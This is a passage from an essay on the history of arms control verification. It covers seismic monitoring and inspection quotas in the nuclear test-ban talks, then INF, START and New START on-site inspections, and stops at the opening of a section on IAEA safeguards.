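The Geneva system soon looked weaker than its designers had believed. An American test series in October 1958 suggested that explosions produced smaller signals than the Rainier data had implied, so more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the system would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons, instead of five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

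Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then presented the theory of muffled explosions, or decoupling. A bomb set off inside a large enough underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, and Latter calculated that the signal might fall by a factor of up to 300. An American review panel thought muffling could make an explosion look only about ten times smaller. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. They later conceded that the theory was valid, but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

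Muffling was a real possibility, though engineers found it difficult. Richards and Zavales report that an American project to test muffling planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion for $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting on the cavity, even though it had no need to hide the work.

Romney's estimate turned out to be far too high. By the early 1970s seismologists had concluded that the number of such ambiguous earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated what a good network could detect. He had also used a formula that exaggerated the explosion needed to produce a given magnitude:

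m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, a scale on which each whole step means waves ten times larger, and Y is the yield in kilotons. The formula equates magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kilotons. Later data lowered that yield to about 10 kilotons for typical explosions in Nevada, and to only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the ground transmits seismic waves more efficiently.

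### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and to inspect a fixed number of suspicious events each year. The number would be about 30 percent of the unidentified events, which the United States thought was enough to deter cheating and expected to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By then the Soviet Union had ended a three-year pause in testing with its largest series of tests yet.

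The number of inspections the United States wanted fell as the data improved. Earlier estimates had put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at about 100 a year, and in 1962 American researchers cut this to about 40. Secretary of State Dean Rusk spoke of 12 inspections at a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27*. He also warned that if the United States named a number while the Soviet Union was refusing all inspection, neutral countries would try to bargain it down. The American draft treaty of August 1962 left the number blank.

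After the Cuban missile crisis both governments wanted an agreement, but they misunderstood each other about the number of yearly inspections. Soviet leaders believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough, and on 19 December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy two or three. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, which was already a large reduction. Zhukov, a Soviet official, said that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also spoken of two or three. Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", according to Norman Cousins, an American editor whose visit to Moscow is the subject of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Khrushchev did not accept until April 1963 that it had been "an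 honest misunderstanding", according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*.

The Soviet number had no seismological basis. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and was offering two or three visits "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". His negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year.

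The Americans had more data but found their own number hard to justify. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko asked how extra seismic stations would change the inspection quota. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, doubted that there was an exact relationship and said that "political judgments" also mattered. Fedorenko replied that the Americans had halved their quota, and that this showed the original had no foundation. Foster had a better practical argument against three inspections. He said a government would have to save one until almost the end of the year in case something happened, leaving only two for the other months.

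American officials were more flexible in private. On 6 February Foster told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that he expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and that intelligence might explain as many as half of them. The policy was to ask for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). At a White House meeting twelve days later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60. He said that six inspections, or eight to ten, would give a "sufficiently high probability" of preventing a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The United States settled on seven that month.

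Negotiators also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. Rusk asked at a press conference, "the number of what?", a remark the American delegation quoted in the United Nations record of the Geneva talks. The United States wanted teams to fly low over the area, search it on the ground and drill if necessary. With few seismic stations nearby to fix the location, each search might cover 700 to 800 square kilometres. The Soviet government wanted to agree on the number first and leave the details until later. Krass recounts in his study for SIPRI that Tsarapkin had earlier compared the American approach to quarrelling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still alive.

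### What four more inspections would have added

The warehouse arithmetic from the first section also applies here. Suppose a year produces 60 suspicious events, some of them secret tests, and the inspecting government chooses which to inspect at random. Suppose too that inspectors recognise any test site they visit. The table gives the chance that they would visit at least one test site. The 25-event columns assume that intelligence has already explained about half of Foster's 50 events.

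| Inspections a year | One test among 60 events | Five tests among 60 events | One test among 25 events | Five tests among 25 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 12% | 50% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% | 28% | 84% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 80% | over 99% |

These figures are illustrative. A government would inspect the most suspicious events first, which would improve its chances of catching a test, but its inspectors might fail to find evidence buried far underground. Still, the table shows why American officials cared about the difference. With 60 suspicious events, going from three inspections to seven roughly doubles the chance of catching a series of five tests. Better seismology could have helped about as much by reducing the number of suspicious events, since three inspections among 25 events work slightly better than seven among 60.

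In both cases a single test would probably escape detection. Foster accepted this because his staff believed that the Soviet Union might hide one test or a few, but not a series large enough to matter. McCone disagreed, and thought the Soviet Union could hide a useful series by planning carefully and using several locations.

### The treaty without underground tests

On 15 April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggested a quota covering several years, which would have eased Foster's problem of holding an inspection in reserve. But on 15 July, when the American and British envoys came to Moscow to negotiate, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections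 a year. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the envoys said they preferred a complete ban but would accept one on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The three governments signed that treaty on 5 August. It left out underground tests, so it did not need inspectors. It contains no verification provisions because each side expected to detect violations with its own national technical means.

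The treaty also let both countries keep developing weapons. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only if the United States kept up an extensive underground testing programme, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, or about one a week.

### A limit on size, unratified for sixteen years

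In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors could clearly detect an explosion close to that limit, but it was disputed whether they could measure its yield accurately. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

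Differences in geology account for much of this dispute. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that seismologists later derived, one for each country's main test site:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A legal explosion of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had exceeded the treaty's limit by a factor of three. American analysts allowed for some difference between the sites, but they argued for years over how much.

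They had seen evidence of the difference long before. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia (now Kyrgyzstan) and reported waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter did not accept the report because it lacked supporting details. Seismologists would now expect both explosions to register about magnitude 4.5.

The treaty provided for the two governments to exchange geological data that would have helped them estimate yields, but only after they had ratified it. They got around this with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists measured a nuclear explosion from close range at the Soviet test site and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. This gave them a yield that did not depend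 on assumptions about distant seismic waves, so they could use it to calibrate their instruments. New protocols in 1990 allowed similar measurements of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had accepted foreigners with drilling equipment at its main test site, a much greater intrusion than four extra inspections a year would have been in 1963.

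### A ban on every explosion

Scientists had also been working on a monitoring system for a complete ban. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, a body attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva, spent two decades developing common methods for recording and exchanging seismic data and testing them in worldwide exercises. For most of that time, no treaty was in prospect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about verifying limits on AI, points out that the comprehensive ban later used concepts the group had tested.

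The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the plan discussed in Geneva in 1960. Fifty primary stations send data continuously, and 120 others supply it on request. Separate networks detect sound waves in the air and sea and sample the air for radioactive material. The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. In Eurasia and North America, the primary stations alone can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25, a much lower threshold than the planners of 1960 expected from a full network of 170.

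The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also replaced the annual quota with a vote on each request. Any party may request an inspection of a suspicious event, and it goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, far short of the two-thirds it needed. A week earlier, Spring (1999) had argued against it in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, another Heritage Foundation paper. He argued that instruments could not reliably detect the smallest explosions and that people would mistake a lack of evidence for proof of compliance. He cited a suspected Russian test that September, about which American intelligence could not reach a firm conclusion. He also argued that the United States could not keep its own weapons reliable without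 testing, an objection that better monitoring could not have resolved.

The US National Academies reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and 2012. The first study concluded that the monitoring system could detect and identify explosions down to about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across most of the Northern Hemisphere's land, if the tester made no effort to hide them. Even with muffling, a state could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. The second study found that tests small enough to escape detection could help some countries develop weapons, but not of a kind that would force the United States to resume testing in response. That is a judgement about military significance, the standard Krass defended, and it does not address the objection that any undetected violation is unacceptable.

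The treaty is still not in force. Nearly 180 states have ratified it, but it requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology in 1996, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out nuclear test explosions this century, and the monitoring network detected all six of its tests.

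Recent accusations concern explosions far smaller than those. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing a complete ban. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for it to determine their cause.

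Although seismologists derived the Kazakhstan formula from much larger explosions at a different site, it suggests that an ordinary blast of about five tons would produce a signal of magnitude 2.75. So would a nuclear explosion of 300 tons if muffling weakened its waves about twentyfold. An American experiment in 1966 achieved more muffling than that, so the accusation is physically possible, but the seismic data alone cannot confirm it.

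### Were the technical doubts decisive?

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to agree a complete ban in 1963 to disagreement over the number of inspections. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher gave a broader explanation in her history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises. She argued that technical evidence limits what people can plausibly claim, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. On this view, what counts as "adequate" verification is a political settlement. A competing explanation is that governments wanted a complete ban but could not have one because the instruments were not good enough.

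There was good reason to doubt that seismologists could reliably locate and identify underground explosions. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion called Gnome in New Mexico. Seismologists misplaced it so badly that the actual site fell outside the 200-square-kilometre area that the Soviet Union had proposed to open for inspection. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, and that estimate alone would have been enough to classify the explosion as an earthquake.

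The American demand for seven inspections was also less arbitrary than Fedorenko suggested. If intelligence could explain half of Foster's 40 to 50 events, 20 to 25 would remain, and the old American rule of inspecting 30 percent would give six to eight inspections. The officials' records of early 1963 don't show anyone deriving the number this way, but the calculation shows that Washington's request was by then roughly in line with the evidence. The 30 percent figure was still a guess about what would deter the Soviet Union.

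Gallagher's account fits the rest of the history better. A complete ban would probably have failed in 1963 even if Khrushchev had accepted an American figure for inspections, because it lacked the votes in Congress, according to Richards and Zavales. The National Security Archive reports that some American officials had opposed a ban since the 1950s because they thought testing preserved the US lead in nuclear weapons. McCone objected to Foster's plan partly because American laboratories would have to give up weapons work. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty largely to isolate China, and a partial ban served that purpose without admitting any inspectors.

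The years after 1963 are the best test of the two explanations. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network planned in Geneva. If poor instruments had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should have followed fairly soon. Instead, the two governments tested underground for another two decades, and when they next agreed on a limit, they set it at 150 kilotons, far above the size of any test they would have had trouble detecting.

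## The INF Treaty and its successors, with foreign inspectors at missile sites

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union, which in 1963 would not accept more than three inspections a year, agreed to let up to 30 American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for as long as 13 years. Two later treaties on long-range weapons, START I and New START, also relied on inspectors. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has given the United States or Russia the right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

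### Missiles on trucks

SALT I could rely on satellites because missile silos don't move. The Soviet SS-20, the main missile at issue in the INF talks, was carried with its launcher on a large truck, which its crew could move at night or keep under a roof when a satellite was due. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1987 speech in which Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, said that satellites had been good enough for counting silos but that a state could hide mobile launchers far more easily. One launcher can also fire several missiles in turn, so even a perfect count of launchers would have missed spare missiles in storage.

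Both sides had reason to worry about missiles they failed to count. The Soviet SS-20 could reach targets across Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that the American Pershing II, based in West Germany, could hit them in Moscow. Flight times were so short that each side might be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

### "Anytime, anywhere"

According to Coe and Vaynman, in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which would have opened nearly every missile-related site in both countries. The Soviet Union refused because its officials thought inspectors would use the visits to study Soviet weapons in general.

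Inspection was only one obstacle in those years. The two governments also disagreed about whether to count British and French missiles, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe. Most of the American warnings about inspection that Coe and Vaynman quote date from 1987 and 1988, when a treaty had become likely or had just been signed, so their evidence explains the final bargain better than it explains the early failure.

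Once American officials had to seriously consider having Soviet inspectors in the United States, they found they could not accept their own proposal, because inspectors might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and military manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspection at all. The plan was nicknamed "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into irrelevant places such as a Kellogg's cereal factory. In 1988 the arms control agency's new director, General William Burns, told Congress that inspection of this kind "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests".

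For years the United States had hardly needed to consider these dangers, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspections. It sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have thought safe to allow at home, since a Soviet refusal would give it the moral high ground. A government's public demand for inspections is therefore weak evidence of how much verification it requires, unless it expects the other side to agree.

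### How the positions changed

In August 1986 the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, debated whether to let foreigners inspect conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. A month later the Soviet Union joined the United States and 33 other countries in the Stockholm Document, which let foreign officers inspect large military exercises and gave the host no right to refuse. The signatories carried out only five of these inspections in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, a New Agency*, an online chapter of the official US history of INF inspections.

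The missile talks then moved quickly. A treaty history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) records that the Soviet Union offered a separate INF agreement on 28 February 1987, and that the United States presented a draft treaty with detailed verification rules on 4 March. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles and admit them to other sites. At one point it offered more access than the Americans wanted. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the United States would send inspectors only to the gates of a missile factory, while his government would let them inside.

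Coe and Vaynman think Soviet leaders changed their minds because they had come to believe that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. If inspectors found these, the leaders thought, it might embarrass the army but would not let them shift the balance of power. Some of the evidence for this comes from the memoirs of politicians who had won the argument, such as Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and they had reason to belittle their opponents. But the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, also show that there was serious interest before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 in inspecting missile plants.

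In late 1983, after the first talks had failed, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory to study how to monitor the exits of a missile factory, and Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, concluded that this technical preparation had an important effect, but only once political conditions had changed.

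Negotiators also made verification easier by replacing a cap on missiles with a complete ban. The outline agreed at Reykjavik would have let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe. In July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to give those up too. Under a complete ban, any such missile seen after the destruction deadline would be a violation. Neither side could hide illegal missiles among legal ones, or test hidden missiles to check that they still worked. In August the United States reduced its inspection demands. A secret missile might be worth more when the other side has none, but the ban also made it easier to recognise as illegal.

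Negotiators argued about inspection until November 1987, less than a month before the signing, partly because the United States wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its sites. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that accepting the same monitoring at home had at times begun to look like "a very expensive trade off".

### Lists, visits and destruction

The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and related equipment, with their locations and dimensions. From 1 July, inspectors had 60 days to check the lists against what they found. American teams carried out 114 of these baseline inspections and Soviet teams 31, because the Soviet Union had many more sites, according to a chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Together they recorded 7,681 items, according to a history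 posted by Almendron (2019). Special teams also measured randomly chosen missiles and launchers of each type, so that later inspectors would not have to rely on the dimensions the owner had declared.

The two countries had about 2,700 missiles to destroy, 846 of them American. Crews at 12 declared sites burned the rocket motors, crushed or cut up the casings, or blew up whole missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Both countries finished within the three years the treaty allowed.

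Inspectors could also make short-notice visits to declared bases and depots, including some that had closed. According to the US government's International Information Programs, each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, and the host had to get them there within nine hours.

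Some former SS-20 bases now housed the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. Inspectors could tell the two types apart without opening the missiles by holding a neutron counter at points along a grid on the floor, as McDonald and colleagues (2011) describe. The SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern of radiation from the SS-25's single warhead.

### Living outside the factory

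Each side could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in the other country. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, where workers had assembled the SS-20 and were still assembling the SS-25. They could not enter the plant, but they watched its exits around the clock, patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. An American nurse who worked there wrote that inspectors had to request permission 24 hours ahead to leave their compound and often did not get it.

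The Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987. Between 400 and 500 vehicles used the plant each week. The inspectors could stop any vehicle with a large enough cargo and compare the cargo with the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage. The United States did not make a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had less need for resident inspectors. The United States accepted them mainly because it wanted its own inspectors at Votkinsk.

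The Americans at Votkinsk had a harder job because the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length, at 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The inspectors needed to detect this 20-centimetre difference through the canister wall without learning how the SS-25 worked.

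The inspectors used an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through a building, between an X-ray source and detectors. The image showed the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to identify the missile. The machine did not image the warhead. Eight times a year, inspectors could also pick a missile and have its canister opened to look inside.

Coe and Vaynman credit American experts with suggesting the machine, while the official US history says Soviet negotiators proposed letting the inspectors use imaging devices. Both accounts may be partly right, since the Americans had developed the technology but could not use it in Votkinsk without Soviet consent.

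CargoScan was not ready to operate until early 1990, and Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the images. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stood in a building under American watch until 9 March, when plant officials removed it. Two more railcars left without a scan the same day. According to an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both sides spent five days at the plant working out new procedures, and CargoScan was in use by the end of the month.

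The United States had regarded the scanner as essential, yet it went without one for about 21 months and kept destroying its own missiles. It evidently required less verification than it had said, at least once the treaty was running. The right to open canisters may have reassured it. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, a purely illustrative figure, eight random openings would have a 10 percent chance of finding a single banned missile. If there were ten banned missiles, the chance of finding at least one would be 67 percent.

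### What the inspectors could miss

American officials knew when they signed the treaty that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Inspectors could visit only the places on the agreed lists and could not demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious building elsewhere. The Soviet Union might have left some missiles off its list, or assembled more at a secret plant while the Americans watched Votkinsk. American intelligence agencies could not check the declared number of SS-20s precisely because their own estimates differed widely.

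Another gap was that the treaty banned only ground-launched cruise missiles, so a ship could legally carry a similar one. General Roland Lajoie, the head of the US inspection agency, said after the first inspections that they had increased his government's confidence but were not "an anytime/anywhere regime".

In early 1990, less than two years after the treaty took effect, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty and had not mentioned them during the talks. It argued that the treaty did not cover them because they belonged to its allies. There were too few to affect the military balance, but the episode showed that the inspectors had not seen every missile in Eastern Europe.

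The officials accepted these gaps because a useful secret force would have needed crews, maintenance, bases and eventually test flights besides a few hidden missiles, and each of these would have given American intelligence another chance to notice it. Paul Nitze's claim of "high confidence, not perfect confidence" was based on this reasoning.

### From START I to New START

START I, signed in July 1991, applied many of the same methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Mayhew and colleagues call its verification system by far the most detailed yet at the time, with a 74-page inspection protocol. New START, signed in April 2010, set a lower limit and used a simpler verification system.

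| | START I (in force 1994–2009) | New START (in force 2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead limit for each side | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| How the parties counted missile warheads | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number actually on each missile |
| Yearly quota of routine inspections | 28 | 18 |
| Inspections carried out | More than 600 by the United States and more than 400 by the Soviet successor states | 328 by both sides together |
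| Resident monitors | Two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States | None |
| Data from missile tests | Recordings from nearly all tests, with encryption mostly banned | Recordings from up to five tests a year |
| Other information | Full data every six months, plus notices of changes | Full data every six months, plus more than 25,000 notices by early 2023 |

New START's inspections were stronger than their smaller quota suggests. Ten of the 18 allowed each year combined two tasks that START I had divided between separate visits, so the 18 covered about as much as 28 START I inspections. Russia also had only about half as many sites to inspect by then. New START gave every missile and bomber its own identification number, whereas START I had numbered only mobile missiles, so inspectors could check each weapon they saw against the list.

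The loss of resident monitors and most test data reduced verification. Smith argues in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020) that this loss left the treaty with serious weaknesses. He had analysed the treaty for the Senate Intelligence Committee, where his work supported the Republicans who opposed it.

Smith mainly objects to how New START counts warheads. Under START I, each missile of a type counted as carrying ten warheads added ten to the total, even if it carried fewer, so monitors only had to count the missiles and multiply. Under New START they had to know how many warheads each missile carried, but they could inspect only ten missiles a year, or 2 to 3 percent of the force. Smith argues that such a small sample could neither prove nor disprove that Russia was observing the limit of 1,550 warheads.

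Inspecting a small sample of missiles cannot prove how many warheads a whole force carries, but it can make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly added three warheads to each of 52 of them, exceeding the warhead limit by about 10 percent. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year, they would have about a 75 percent chance of picking at least one overloaded missile, assuming Russia could not remove the extra warheads before they arrived. Finding one missile with more warheads than declared would not prove that the whole force was over the limit, but it would show that the declaration was false.

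Smith's objection about breakout is stronger. Missiles under New START could carry fewer warheads than they had room for, and each side could store the spare warheads and quickly reload them in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that Russia could have increased the warheads on its missiles by a third this way, and the United States by more. The treaty also set no limit on mobile missiles in storage, and no Americans remained at Votkinsk to count new ones as they left the plant. He puts the cost of running both INF monitoring sites at $12.4 million a year, a small sum for a defence budget.

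Much of Smith's criticism concerns what New START allowed, which more inspectors would not have changed. He reports that American intelligence thought Russia unlikely to cheat on the warhead limit because it had a more attractive legal option. He also concedes that Russia appeared to have complied. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, a few more than the required two-thirds.

### The 9M729 missile

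The INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty specified. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* says that each country then had only its national technical means to check on the other. The treaty's joint commission could discuss complaints but had no agreed procedure for challenge inspections.

American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. By the end of 2011 they had identified a possible violation of the INF Treaty. They raised it privately with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia had begun to deploy the missile by early 2017. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August.

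In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had concealed the violation. The treaty let a state test a missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

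Russia's foreign ministry denied this, saying that it had neither designed nor tested the missile for a forbidden range (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Russia also accused the United States of violations, including using missile-defence launchers in Europe that could fire cruise missiles. According to the Carnegie analysis, a deliberate violation was unlikely, and Russia was probably trying to soften the American position on missile defence. That view is hard to reconcile with the years of testing and the deployment that followed. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

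The old inspection system probably would not have caught the 9M729, although RUSI regards the lack of inspections as a serious weakness of the treaty. Smith points out that resident monitors could only count missiles at a declared plant, and that finding secret activity was always left to national technical means. Inspectors also cannot measure a missile's range by looking at it. When Russia displayed a 9M729 canister and launcher in January 2019 and gave a range of 480 kilometres, American officials stayed away because they thought the display could prove nothing. A challenge inspection might have done more to settle the Russian complaint about launchers, since an inspector could at least have examined the equipment.

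Mayhew and colleagues instead conclude that governments should take such disputes to the joint commission early and privately, before either side takes a public position. The United States did raise this violation privately for more than a year before going public, but Russia still denied it. American intelligence had found the violation about five years before the missile was in service, so Washington had time to respond, as it had with the Krasnoyarsk radar. This time, however, it had no future agreement to offer that Russia wanted enough to give up the weapon.

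Russia later became more flexible. It proposed a freeze on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and revised the offer in 2020 and 2021. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, notes in the VCDNP's *Assessing the Prospects for Russia's INF 2.0 Proposal* that the freeze would have covered the 9M729 and that Russia was willing to develop verification measures for it. Private talks in January 2022 showed some promise but ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

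### Inspections stop

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021 but never resumed the inspections. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating its duty to allow inspections.

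On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in New START. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits and keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement, but it stopped supplying the data the treaty required. The United States withheld its own data in return.

American confidence in Russian compliance declined gradually after inspections stopped. In its report on 2024, the State Department said it could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year, and it thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times. So four years after the last inspection, American intelligence could still rule out a large violation but could not confirm exact compliance. That may be adequate by the standard of the 1970s, though the estimate will probably become less certain as the last detailed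 declarations age.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections and did not become a treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes this as the end of the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces. Two months later, Mayhew and colleagues wrote that nothing had replaced it. Each country now depends on its own satellites and other intelligence, as it did under SALT.

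Some researchers have proposed that each side make its missiles visible to the other's satellites instead of admitting inspectors. A government could ask to see a particular base, and the host would open silo doors or drive mobile launchers into the open while a satellite passed overhead. The INF Treaty included an early version of this. For up to three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and display the launchers outside. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply and had to leave everything visible for 12 hours.

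Such displays would be much easier to accept than inspectors because no foreigners would enter the base. They would also be harder to evade than ordinary satellite photography because the host could not choose the place or the day. But a satellite cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Displays could support a limit on missiles and launchers, or START I's method of assigning a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, but they could not verify New START's limit on deployed warheads.

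## Nuclear safeguards, where the required assurance was written down in numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has put in writing, with figures, how likely its inspectors must be to detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material. The missile treaties never specified how likely inspectors had to be to find a hidden missile. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check, through a system it calls safeguards, that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium to bombs.

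The model agreement for these states gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not define "timely" or "significant", as the physicist Thomas Cochran explains in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). An advisory group of experts worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 proposed figures for the amount of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. It offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The group did not say how long governments would need to respond to a diversion.

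### Eight kilograms and one month

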